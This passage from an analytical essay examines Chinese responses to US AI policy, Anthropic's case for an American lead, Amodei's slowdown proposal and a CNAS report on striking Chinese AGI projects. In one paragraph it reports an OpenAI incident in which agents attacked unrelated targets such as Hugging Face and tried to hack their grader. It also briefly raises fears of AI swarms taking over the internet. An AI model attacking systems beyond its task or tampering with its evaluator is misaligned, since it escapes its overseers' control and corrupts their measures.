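The conference also adopted a 13-point document, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). It describes AI as an "international public good" and the United Nations as the "main channel" for governing it. The plan calls for respect for national sovereignty and says leading countries should help developing ones with data centres, training and data. It does not mention the United States, dominance or hegemony.

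The two plans conflict most plainly over international bodies, since the White House wants to reduce Chinese influence in them and China wants them to do more. The Chinese plan also qualifies its support for openness by asking for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources, which leaves each government to decide what is sensitive.

Officials probably had the 13 points ready before Washington published anything, although the timing made all this look like a reply. The conference takes place every year, and China had made similar proposals in 2023 and 2024. State media soon used the contrast with Trump's plan. On 4 August, *China Daily* published *Use AI for global prosperity, not for dominance*, a signed opinion column by Zhang Xi (2025). It supplied the motive that the premier had left out: "some nations want to weaponize this key technology for geopolitical dominance".

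### From the premier to Mao Ning and Xi

Mao Ning repeated this position on 5 June 2026, when she said that AI "should not be owned by major countries". She was answering a question from the state broadcaster CCTV about Western talk of a Sino-American race, according to the transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026* (2026). The CCTV reporter added that companies from both countries were still working together. Neither the reporter nor Mao mentioned the Action Plan, which was by then almost a year old, so her remark is poor evidence of how the ministry interpreted the plan.

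Mao's wording, that AI should not be owned by major countries, also covers China. The ministry's summary of Xi's speech in Shanghai six weeks later called China "a responsible major country". A second Xinhua version, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026), uses "exclusive domain", which is closer to the Chinese idiom than "owned". Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) presented Mao's answer as a rebuttal of Western "hype" and quoted an economist, Liu Gang, on how much Chinese and American companies still cooperate.

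On 17 July, Xi came closer to saying who was to blame. According to *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026), he said AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country". The ministry's summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), omits that phrase but includes his objection to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

By then the premier's proposal had become the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Ng and Chan report that 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement with China. They quote George Chen, a consultant at the Asia Group, who saw the organisation as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group that secures AI supply chains. Chen also said that China "will not let America be the monopoly of AI technology". His interpretation is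 blunter than anything the premier, Mao or Xi said.

Xi also warned of a new "historical injustice" in AI. Analysts told CNA in *Xi Jinping warns of 'new historical injustice' in AI* (2026) that this draws on an old Chinese story about the consequences of falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. The official objection to one country's dominance therefore also has a domestic source that has little to do with what the White House wrote in 2025.

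### Whether the American aim had changed

Chinese scholars were more willing than officials to say what they thought Washington wanted. The scholars disagreed about whether Trump had changed the aim of American policy or only its methods.

In *Behind America's New AI Policy* (2025), an English essay for China-US Focus, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy argues that Biden and Trump had the same aim, to keep America's technological lead and win the global competition. There is good evidence for this continuity, since Jake Sullivan had asked for "as large of a lead as possible" in chips in 2022.

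According to Xiao, Washington has changed how it tries to win. The Trump administration believes regulation slows the country down, and the Action Plan penalises states with strict AI rules by steering federal money elsewhere. The government promotes data centres at "wartime speed", with more nuclear power to run them, and uses tariffs to bring chipmaking back to the United States. It thinks large, established organisations have been too slow to use AI, so it encourages them to try the technology first and work out standards as they go. It also wants the armed forces to use more AI to preserve American military superiority.

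Xiao attributes these choices to the influence of the "tech right", a movement of conservative entrepreneurs and investors in Silicon Valley who favour free markets and oppose what they call "woke culture". David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, helped draft the plan, and other technology executives took government posts or gave informal advice. Xiao's explanation is close to the domestic and commercial reading, but he gives more weight to ideology than to profit and uses ideology to explain the plan's methods, not its aim.

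The essay never mentions China or quotes the phrase "global dominance", and it says little about the third pillar. It makes the plan look like an industrial strategy with a military component. Xiao was writing for an international audience and may have wanted to explain American policy without making an accusation.

### "Locking in the gap"

A month later, Lu and Cai (2025) argued in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition* that the aim itself had changed. The paper appeared in Chinese in the academic *Pacific Journal*. Lu Chuanying is a professor and vice-dean at Tongji University in Shanghai, where Cai Yue is a doctoral student. The journal received their manuscript on 8 July, two weeks before the Action Plan came out, and they revised it in September, so they had probably formed much of their view before the White House declared a race for dominance.

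Lu and Cai Yue see three main changes in American policy. The first is "de-ethicalization" (去伦理化). Trump repealed Biden's order on safe and trustworthy AI, and Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the future. But American practice had not gone as far as the speeches. Lu and Cai note that new White House instructions to federal agencies still require some risk management.

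They also argue that sanctions have grown into a system covering chips, cloud computing, finance and people. They call it a "big yard with deep walls" (大院深墙), a play on Biden's "small yard, high fence". They think Washington is rebuilding its alliances around American industry and is less interested in shared rules than it was under Biden.

In their account, several pressures produced these changes. AI had become enormously expensive with no certain return, and it needed so much electricity that energy became part of AI policy. The tech right had gained power in Washington. Cheap, open Chinese models such as DeepSeek's had narrowed the American lead.

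Lu and Cai Yue's most important claim is that Washington moved from "continuing to lead" (继续领先) to "locking in the gap" (锁死差距) once the two countries' models performed about equally well. They argue that staying ahead was enough while the United States led by a generation, but that Washington now wants "absolute dominance" and hopes to turn the gap into a structural chasm that China cannot cross (无法逾越的结构鸿沟).

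Lu and Cai Yue describe a gap that is meant to be permanent, which is closer to the decisive-advantage reading than Hu Dingkun's "technology gap" or the widening gap in Cai Cuihong's 2025 paper. Their account meets half of the strict definition, because they say that China could not catch up but not that it would be unable to resist American power. Their mechanism also differs from Aschenbrenner's, since blockades and control of resources keep the gap open and AGI plays no part.

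The evidence for such a strong claim is thin. They cite defence budgets and the growing list of sanctioned companies, which show that Washington was trying to slow China down but not that it expected to do so permanently. They do not quote Trump's call for "unchallenged" dominance, which would have supported their case. The renewed sale of Nvidia's H20 chip to China counts against the claim, but they argue that the conditions attached to it still served American security and business.

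Some of their references are also unreliable. They write that a 2025 Pentagon plan made generative language models a core part of rapid military decisions, but their footnote cites a news item from March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. They also credit the Trump administration with tightening purchasing rules in February 2024, when Biden was president. These slips don't refute the argument about the gap, but they are a reason to check its factual support.

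The paper also describes American aims more mildly in a table comparing three administrations, which lists "global market dominance" (全球市场主导) as a strategic priority of Trump's second term. Elsewhere Lu and Cai Yue write of an ambition for "unipolar hegemony" (单极霸权). *Zhudao* (主导), translated here as "dominance", can mean simply playing the leading role, while *baquan* (霸权), or "hegemony", is always an accusation. Lu and Cai use both terms for the same government without explaining how one leads to the other.

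### Why Lu and Cai Yue still expect cooperation

Although Lu and Cai describe an American attempt to fix China permanently in second place, they argue in the last part of the paper that talking to Washington is still worthwhile. In their view, neither country can contain the effects of a military AI that goes out of control, a flood of faked video or an automated attack on a power grid, so both need a minimum of agreement however badly they get on.

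They proposed agreed limits on the most dangerous uses, compatible methods of safety testing and a crisis line modelled on the Cold War hotline. They expected official cooperation to be extremely difficult under Trump, but universities and companies could keep contact going in the meantime, as Harvard, Tsinghua and Microsoft's research laboratory did during his first term. The American and Chinese governments had agreed in 2023 on the need to discuss AI risks, and held a first round of talks in May 2024.

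A hotline fits their account of American aims, because a country that wants to stay permanently ahead still doesn't want an accidental war. Their suggestion of joint research on generative AI and brain-inspired computing is much harder to reconcile with that account, because a government trying to make the gap impossible to close would have no reason to share such work. Either they doubted that American policy was as settled as they had claimed, or this part of the paper describes what they would like to happen.

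### From technology to power

In *从技术到权力* ("From Technology to Power"), published in the journal *Contemporary China and World*, Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo (2026) argue that the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations differed over how much to regulate AI but all treated it as a tool for strengthening the economy and national security. Cai and Wang argue that Trump has added a "logic of power" (权力逻辑) in his second term, and that this now comes first.

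The argument has three parts. First, AI has become a component of national power in its own right, like a large economy or army. Second, AI is an expression of Trump's personal power, since he makes policy with a small circle of loyal advisers and cancels Biden's measures partly to prove himself right. Third, Washington seeks power over AI itself by trying to control the whole chain from energy and chips to the models that other countries use.

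Cai and Wang Yibo then describe how the administration builds this power. At home it needs computing, electricity and a workforce that can use AI, and it has tried to take regulation away from the states. Abroad it relies on exports, alliances and technical standards. On the day of the Action Plan, Trump signed an order promoting "full-stack" export packages of American chips, models and software. In 2026 Washington added a plan for a "Tech Corps" of Americans who would help developing countries use these systems.

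Cai and Wang Yibo's case is strongest on this foreign programme. A country that has built its data centres around American equipment cannot easily replace them, so a sale creates lasting dependence. They say this turns ordinary commercial relations into a hierarchy (层级化权力依附关系) with the United States at the top. Membership depends less on being a democracy than it did under Biden, and more on using American technology and following American export rules. They conclude that the contest has moved from technical leadership to control of the ecosystem.

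Cai and Wang Yibo are less convincing when they describe a sharp break between the two logics. They write that Trump's first administration saw AI as a key tool for consolidating America's global technological hegemony, which sounds like a search for power, and that Biden treated AI as a battlefield between democracy and authoritarianism. They also concede that Trump kept the older technological approach and added to it, so it would be safer to describe his approach as more openly about power than as a change of logic.

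Their account of Trump's dealings with AI companies is also difficult to test, because it fits deregulation, punishment and new regulation equally well and so can't be used to predict which to expect. When he frees companies from regulation, they say he is using them to increase American power. They also use power to explain why the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company objected to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. They interpret reports in May 2026 that the White House might review new models before release the same way, because a model with strong hacking abilities could threaten the government's control. The Anthropic dispute is good evidence that the administration wanted obedience from an American company, but weaker evidence of the administration's aims towards other countries.

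### Victor Gao's promise

At the Penang Peace Dialogue in Malaysia in September 2026, Victor Gao said that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". He also accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026), which drew on the *South China Morning Post*. He thought open Chinese models could challenge American dominance, and that China's control of rare earths could limit how far the United States turned AI into military power.

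The headline attributed the warning to "China", but Gao was not speaking as an official. He is vice-president of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank. The officials had all said that AI *should* not belong to one country or a few. Gao said that China would not *allow* it and named a means of pressure, which turns the officials' principle into something like a threat. A reader who took him for a government spokesman would think Beijing had announced a policy of preventing such control.

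Weeks later Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said nearly the reverse. He told *Newsweek* that relations should be "a race of catching up with one another", not a wrestling match with a winner and a loser, according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026). Xie was speaking just after a summit and had good reason to be conciliatory, but his words carry an authority that Gao's do not.

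### Customers or dependants

Gao interprets dominance mainly as military power, while Xiao describes an effort to lead in technology and industry. Lu and Cai Yue start with markets and standards but end by describing power over other states, as do Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo. The Action Plan gives some support to all these interpretations, because the White House expects whoever has the largest AI ecosystem to gain both economic and military benefits.

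The conditions on exports are the best indication that Washington wants more than market share. If that were its only aim, it would sell to nearly anyone who could pay, with little concern for what else they bought. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans*, a comparison of the American and Chinese documents, finds that the White House intends to favour countries that join "America's AI alliance" and align their export controls with Washington's. Just Security expects that Washington may also use AI exports to draw in countries that have balanced between the two powers, such as the Gulf states.

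Those terms include a change in the buyer's policy towards a third country, which is more than a supplier normally asks for. They support Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo's claim that Washington wants influence over other governments as well as their business. They do not show that buyers become mere instruments of American rules, as the two scholars come close to saying. The Gulf states can bargain because they have money and energy that American companies want. The terms also do not show that Washington expects a permanent lead over China. Trump's epigraph is the closest the plan comes to evidence of that expectation.

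### Two plans with similar ends

Just Security also argues against taking either government's language too seriously. Washington talks about dominance and Beijing about solidarity, but both want to spread AI through their own economies, win users abroad and keep safety from slowing development.

| | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | Global dominance in AI | A public good that benefits humanity |
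| Use in the economy | Faster adoption in health care, energy, farming and defence | "AI Plus" in manufacturing, health care, farming and other fields |
| Spread abroad | Full-stack packages for allies and partners | Infrastructure, training and open-source projects, especially for developing countries |
| Open models | Supports them, partly for their "geostrategic value" | Supports them as a way to share technology |
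| Safety | Names particular risks and the agencies that must test for them | Calls for testing and emergency response in general terms |

On paper, the American plan covers safety in more detail than the Chinese one, even though Lu and Cai Yue accuse Washington of abandoning ethics. Both governments also export their own values. The White House wants federal agencies to buy only models free of what it considers ideological bias, and Beijing vets models for agreement with "core socialist values".

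The White House plan, however, is a programme for the government's own agencies, while the Chinese text is an appeal to the world, released through a conference. China's domestic policy would be a fairer comparison, and Beijing has been less modest there. Its 2017 AI plan aimed to gain a "first mover advantage".

Chinese scholars also say openly that they want China to have influence. Lu and Cai Yue hope that China will build a new "normative advantage" (规范优势) in global governance, and Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo want it to lead the agenda as well as take part. In *China's AI Strategy*, the political economist Di Dongsheng compares the spread of open Chinese models to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside". Sinification, the newsletter that translated the essay, summarises this as "building dominance" from the periphery, using the same word as Gao, who says China will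 never let any country achieve dominance.

Open models somewhat reduce the dependence that Cai and Wang Yibo fear. A government can keep using an open Chinese model it has downloaded after a quarrel with Beijing, but it can lose access to a rented, closed American model overnight. However, the White House also promotes open models, and China offers more than models. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes a national plan from July 2026 that includes better access to computing power, and a foreign data centre full of Huawei processors would be about as hard to replace as one full of Nvidia's.

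The clearest remaining difference is that the Chinese plan contains no request to restrict trade with the United States. In practice, the pressure may be less one-sided than it is in the documents. According to NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026), sources told the *South China Morning Post* in August 2026 that both governments had been pressing Southeast Asian countries to join their AI frameworks. Dylan Loh, who teaches foreign policy at NTU in Singapore, said such pressure was not new, but that the major powers were now "much more prepared" to apply it in public.

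## American AI company leaders who call for holding China back

The US government denies that it wants to hold China back as a whole, but Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, openly says he wants to slow Chinese AI down. He also warns that people could lose control of AI and says the industry should move more carefully. Chinese writers have had to decide how these positions relate.

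### Anthropic's case for an American lead

Two weeks before Trump returned to office in January 2025, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), an opinion article in The Wall Street Journal. They wrote that the new administration could establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world".

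Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that came close to the best American ones, and Amodei wrote an essay arguing that export controls still mattered. Around the same time, he told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek had joined three to five American companies near the frontier, and that staying there would depend on how many chips it could get. The American political scientist Jeffrey Ding quotes the essay's military argument in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Amodei thought that even if the two countries had equally good AI, China could direct more talent and money to military uses. Its large industrial base would then help it "take a commanding lead on the global stage".

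In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions, wherever those companies operate. Tarun Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic executive, told a Senate committee that no other frontier company had gone so far, and that AI companies have "a responsibility to put America's national security first". Chinese readers who already suspect American AI companies of serving the state would probably take that statement as clear confirmation.

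Anthropic made its fullest argument for holding China back in *2028* (May 2026), which describes two possible worlds. In one, Washington has closed the gaps in its chip controls and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Washington has not acted, Chinese models are only months behind, and China adopts them in its economy and armed forces faster than democracies do.

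The argument rests on America's advantage in chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A company with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and its models increasingly help build their successors. Anthropic therefore expects an advantage in chips to compound into "a durable lead in AI itself".

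This is close to the decisive-advantage reading, because having the lead would make it easier to extend. But Anthropic rejects the idea that there is a point at which one country wins for good, and in its preferred scenario China gets similar abilities a year or two later. It wants the lead so that democracies can write the rules for AI and deter aggression. It also says its concern is the Communist Party's use of AI for repression, and that it does not seek to harm the interests of the Chinese people.

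### Ding's American critique

Ding, who teaches at George Washington University and translates Chinese writing on AI, described the post as dogma. He is an American criticizing an American company, so his objections are not evidence of what people in China think, though some Chinese critics share them.

Ding complains that the deadline keeps moving. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, but the 2026 post has it arriving by 2028. Ding also thinks that Anthropic greatly underestimates how long countries take to absorb a new technology. Armies needed decades to make full use of electricity, and Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI takes ten years to affect national power, the drawbacks of export controls matter more, including the risk that they push China to build its own chips. Ding adds that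 tighter chip controls will undermine the safety cooperation Anthropic says it wants.

The complaint about deadlines has held up the worst. By September 2026, Amodei was reporting that AI had already begun to speed up its own development. Ding had acknowledged that this might make AI spread faster than earlier technologies, but he discussed the possibility only briefly. His point about absorption holds up better, because a company can finish a model long before an army learns how to use it.

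### Slowing down only as far as the lead allows

On 12 September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation. His second was an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

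He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, if they could verify compliance.

The second step, a slowdown among American companies, should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes, according to the passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). If American companies are six months ahead, they can lose up to six months before Chinese projects that have not slowed down overtake them.

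A larger lead therefore allows a longer slowdown. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that Amodei asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of foreign data centres. He also wanted action against distillation and the theft of models. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) quoted him as writing that these measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years.

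*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's reasons for thinking a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger." He thought Chinese projects would run safety risks that American companies were carefully preventing, and that if they escaped those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily. Shultz objects that Amodei gave no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about safety. Anthropic had offered some in May, when it cited a finding that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. But Chinese officials are not indifferent to safety. The head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

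### The Foreign Ministry's answer

Guo Jiakun was answering a reporter's question about Amodei's essay when he made his 14 September remark, quoted earlier, about fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition". Xinhua, however, presents the remark as a response to Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk together. Guo added that hampering AI governance served no one's interest. He also called AI "a consequential technology for the well-being of all humanity" and said all parties should promote its open and inclusive development.

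Guo did not name Amodei, mention chips, or say whether frontier development should slow down. It is also unclear whether he meant fear of AI or fear of China. In the first case, the ministry was dismissing the safety warning, while in the second it could accept the warning and reject only the part about a Chinese lead. Chinese and American officials were planning to discuss frontier AI safety that same month, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), so Guo had good reason to leave both possibilities open.

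Some reports made the official reaction sound harsher than it was. Stan wrote that the Commerce Ministry had called the essay "further proof" that Washington was pursuing technological hegemony. But the Associated Press links the ministry's comments to the American advisory on distillation, which the ministry had answered three days before Amodei published the essay. Guancha's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026) similarly presents a complaint by Mao Ning about attacks on China alongside the essay, but she made it on 11 September, the day before the essay appeared.

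### An arm of Washington?

*Global Times* was much blunter in a short unsigned commentary, *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) ("Targeting China's AI! America's 'Tech Right' Serves Up a Cold War Script"). It granted that AI carries real risks for everyone, but said Amodei wanted to choke China first and negotiate a joint slowdown later. According to the commentary, the real purpose was to contain (遏制) Chinese AI, protect Washington's monopolistic hegemony (垄断霸权) in frontier technology and shut China out of global AI governance.

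The charge that Amodei wants to contain China requires little inference, because he said he wanted to slow its progress. The Western technology site The Decoder had also drawn the comparison with the Cold War in June, when it published *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* about an earlier essay of his.

The commentary is weaker where it moves from Amodei's aims to Washington's. Trump rejected a slowdown the day after the essay appeared, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, a leading figure of the tech right, said that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down by themselves if they thought their models were dangerous. The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which makes it odd to describe Amodei as the government's instrument or as a member of the tech right. He had also written that his three steps need not happen strictly in order, which leaves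 room for talks with Beijing from the start.

Washington adopted one of Amodei's proposals in November, when it restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. But the idea was already popular in Congress when he supported it. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to do this in January, by 369 votes to 22.

### Lobbyists who may mean what they say

Most of the Chinese commentators treated Amodei as a lobbyist with his own interests. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that a company whose product seems to decide the fate of nations becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its political importance and its valuation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, whose 2025 essay had attributed American policy partly to ideology, now emphasised competition. Anthropic sells closed models, and cheaper open ones from China were threatening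 its business.

Anthropic's preparations to go public gave this domestic and commercial reading some support. The reading does not easily explain why Anthropic turned away Chinese-owned customers a year earlier or invited outsiders to inspect its work.

In *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026), Hu Xijin, a former editor of *Global Times*, wrote that he believed Amodei wanted to remove the risks of AI but also wanted to turn a slowdown in frontier AI into a cage for China. Hu argued that Amodei could not do this himself, so he had to mobilise the American government. Hu added that even Altman had not publicly attacked China's open models. That is a fair distinction about tone, but OpenAI had also accused Chinese companies of distillation.

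The finance account Gongfu Caijing (功夫财经) also took the fear seriously. In *三大巨头，紧急刹车* (2026) ("Three Giants Slam on the Brakes"), it called the essay a howl of despair and paraphrased Amodei's condition as "I can go slow, but first you have to be left far behind". It expected safety rules to shield the largest companies from competition, because only they could afford resident evaluators.

*AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳* ("AI is the Nine Yin Manual, but Dario Amodei is not Wang Chongyang"), a DoNews column by She Zongming, makes a similar point using a Jin Yong martial-arts novel. In the novel, the master Wang Chongyang wins a dangerous manual in a contest, then seals it away and forbids his disciples to study it. She Zongming thinks the worry about AI is well founded, but that Amodei cannot play Wang's part because he makes his living from the manual and the other schools do not accept him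 as a neutral judge.

Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) suggests why some Chinese readers look for a motive other than the stated one. Political analysts in Beijing study balance sheets and polls, and often miss how deeply some Americans believe what they say. In Seoul that summer, Zhang told a Chinese man who works in the field that Amodei supports export controls because he thinks democracies must dominate a technology this powerful. The man found this explanation almost too simple to be true.

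Zhang also describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who expected AI to match his specialist work within a year. He was frightened of what AI could do, but didn't trust OpenAI or Anthropic to share the technology, and compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. His alarm about AI made him more determined to keep working at DeepSeek. The post was one employee's opinion, though Zhang found that most online comments supported it.

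### Zhou Deyu's farce

Six days before Amodei's essay, the Guancha columnist Zhou Deyu (周德宇, 2026) mocked American claims about AI in *AI的“奥本海默时刻”？第一次是悲剧，第二次是笑剧* ("AI's 'Oppenheimer Moment'? First as Tragedy, Then as Farce"). To remind readers that AI depends on physical infrastructure, Zhou begins with a 3 September outage that took OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's services offline for more than three hours.

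Zhou then discusses Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer*. Zhou argues that the United States was able to build the bomb because it was the world's leading industrial country and could quickly put up laboratories and plants wherever the scientists needed them. Zhou says it has since lost that position and that Trump is driving scientists away. Zhou also points to Nazi Germany, which relied on "wonder weapons" and lost to a country with more shells and food.

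Zhou gives domestic and commercial reasons why Americans promise so much from AI. Zhou calls the industry's promises 画饼, drawing cakes that nobody will eat. In Zhou's account, talk of using AI to revive factories in a country without a manufacturing base is a way to cheat people out of money, and in the war with Iran, AI was mainly used to comfort Trump with victories that did not exist. The beneficiaries are all inside the United States. But Zhou also says that Americans who call for new Manhattan Projects want to keep their country ahead, so profit and vanity explain the exaggeration better than they explain the goal of staying ahead.

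Zhou's argument depends on the claim that AI is essentially like every earlier technology. If AI can speed up the invention of other technologies, including better AI, the comparison with German rockets is much less reassuring. Anthropic and Zhou both think physical resources will decide the contest, but Anthropic counts chips, where the United States is far ahead, while Zhou counts factories and electricity. In 2025 Amodei had used Zhou's point for the opposite purpose, naming China's industrial base as a reason equally good AI would favour Beijing.

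### Why the warning loses force

Chinese readers who want to dismiss Amodei's safety warning can find a reason in the same essay. Amodei says that AI is dangerous enough to justify slowing its development, but not if that means losing to China, and he calls for measures that would put China further behind. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, told *Global Times* that this was contradictory because Amodei admits that a global slowdown needs China's cooperation.

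Amodei answers that the American lead makes caution possible. In a close race, companies on both sides feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic argued in May that talks on safety would go best while the United States held a large advantage, because Washington would then have more influence over Beijing. Amodei also told CBS that all sides should eventually agree on a speed limit. He did not know whether that was possible, because the military advantages of getting ahead were so large, but he thought they should try.

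The reasoning is consistent, but it solves the problem only for the Americans. A lead gives American companies time to be careful, but Chinese companies have a reason to use that time to catch up. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institution, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it has little time left to act.

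Amodei compared talks with China to the Cold War negotiations to limit strategic weapons, according to a Radio France Internationale report that the anti-Communist site Aboluo reposted as *他存心置北京于死地* (2026) ("He Is Bent on Destroying Beijing"). But Washington and Moscow agreed on those limits when their arsenals were roughly equal, whereas Amodei wants to widen the American lead before or during the talks. Shultz reports that Amodei told CBS the two countries could probably sign one agreement, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. A general slowdown would require far more of Beijing, which would have to let foreigners verify its compliance while they continued to deny it chips.

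## The 2026 think-tank report on stopping a Chinese AGI by force

Amodei wanted to slow Chinese AI by withholding chips. About two weeks before his essay appeared, a Washington think tank published a report on what the United States could do if China was about to build AGI first anyway. One option was to bomb the data centres. Within days of the first press report, Chinese news sites told readers that Americans had proposed this.

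### What Stokes wrote

Jacob Stokes wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published on 27 August. He worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of the centre's Indo-Pacific Security Program. CNAS (2025) says that it takes no institutional positions and that the views in its publications are the authors' alone, so attributing Stokes's ideas to the think tank overstates their backing.

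Stokes does not predict when AGI will arrive, or whether it will. He asks readers to suppose that it is imminent or already exists, and describes what follows as "informed speculation". He suggests five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the information that people around the world receive
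- new military capabilities
- large-scale accidents, in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals or escape control
- political effects that follow from the technology

Stokes writes that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a government would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thought a lead of a year or two could be militarily decisive. Stokes also doubts that AGI is the guiding aim of Chinese AI policy.

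Stokes divides the future into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is close to achieving it, one has it alone, and both have it. A government that has fallen behind would be tempted to use force in the middle two. He warns that the phases may blur together if nobody can tell exactly when AGI has arrived, which would make any decision to intervene harder.

Some of Stokes's nine recommendations are conciliatory or cautious, such as opening diplomatic channels on AI with allies and China, and tracking how close AI systems are to important thresholds. Others are openly directed against China. He wants Washington to keep American resources and technology from helping Chinese AI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. He also recommends a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI project.

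Stokes leaves bombs and data centres out of the executive summary and discusses them in the body of the report, where he considers what a "laggard state" could do about a rival's AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that it could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" through infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thought a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also observed that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", but called this the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French technology site Developpez.com.

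According to Aboluo's *他抛出导火索！美军轰炸中共国？* (2026), Stokes later explained on social media that he had been analysing the choices open to either country if it fell behind. The neutral term "laggard state" fits this explanation, but the exercise he recommended deals only with how to stop China. That recommendation is better evidence for the containment reading than the passage about bombing, because Stokes actually advised the government to hold the exercise.

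### What Stokes said a week later

Stokes discussed the report at an online event on Thursday 3 September, US Eastern time, the date given in SETN's *陸恐先實現「通用人工智慧」* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Another Taiwanese account dates the event to 4 September, but Guancha had already published a story about it by 7:41 that morning.

According to the *South China Morning Post*, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared the task to that of policymakers in the early nuclear age, who learned how the weapons worked and used the science to develop policy.

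This was a request for preparation rather than an attack, but it went further than listing strikes as one of several options, because an agency that collects intelligence to justify a strike has begun to plan for one. These remarks gave Chinese commentators more reason to worry than the executive summary did.

### From "consider" to "propose"

The headline of Guancha's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) means "'Extremely reckless': US think tank actually proposes attacking Chinese data centres". The opening sentence is more careful, saying that CNAS is "publicly discussing" (公开讨论) strikes, and the article acknowledges near the end that a think-tank report is not a government decision. China.com's military channel reran the story and changed "attacking" in the headline to "military strikes" (军事打击).

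On 5 September the Shanghai outlet Kankan News (看看新闻) covered the report in *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026) and altered what Stokes had said at the event. In Guancha's version, he said American agencies should work out what intelligence would provide grounds (依据) for a strike. Kankan left out the question of whether to attack and reported him as saying that the agencies should work out what intelligence they need to carry out a strike.

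Western editors were no more careful. The headline on the technology site TechRadar, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026), turned an option into an instruction. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, uses the same verb as Guancha's headline. Despite a disclaimer, a reader could easily mistake the entry for the view of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation.

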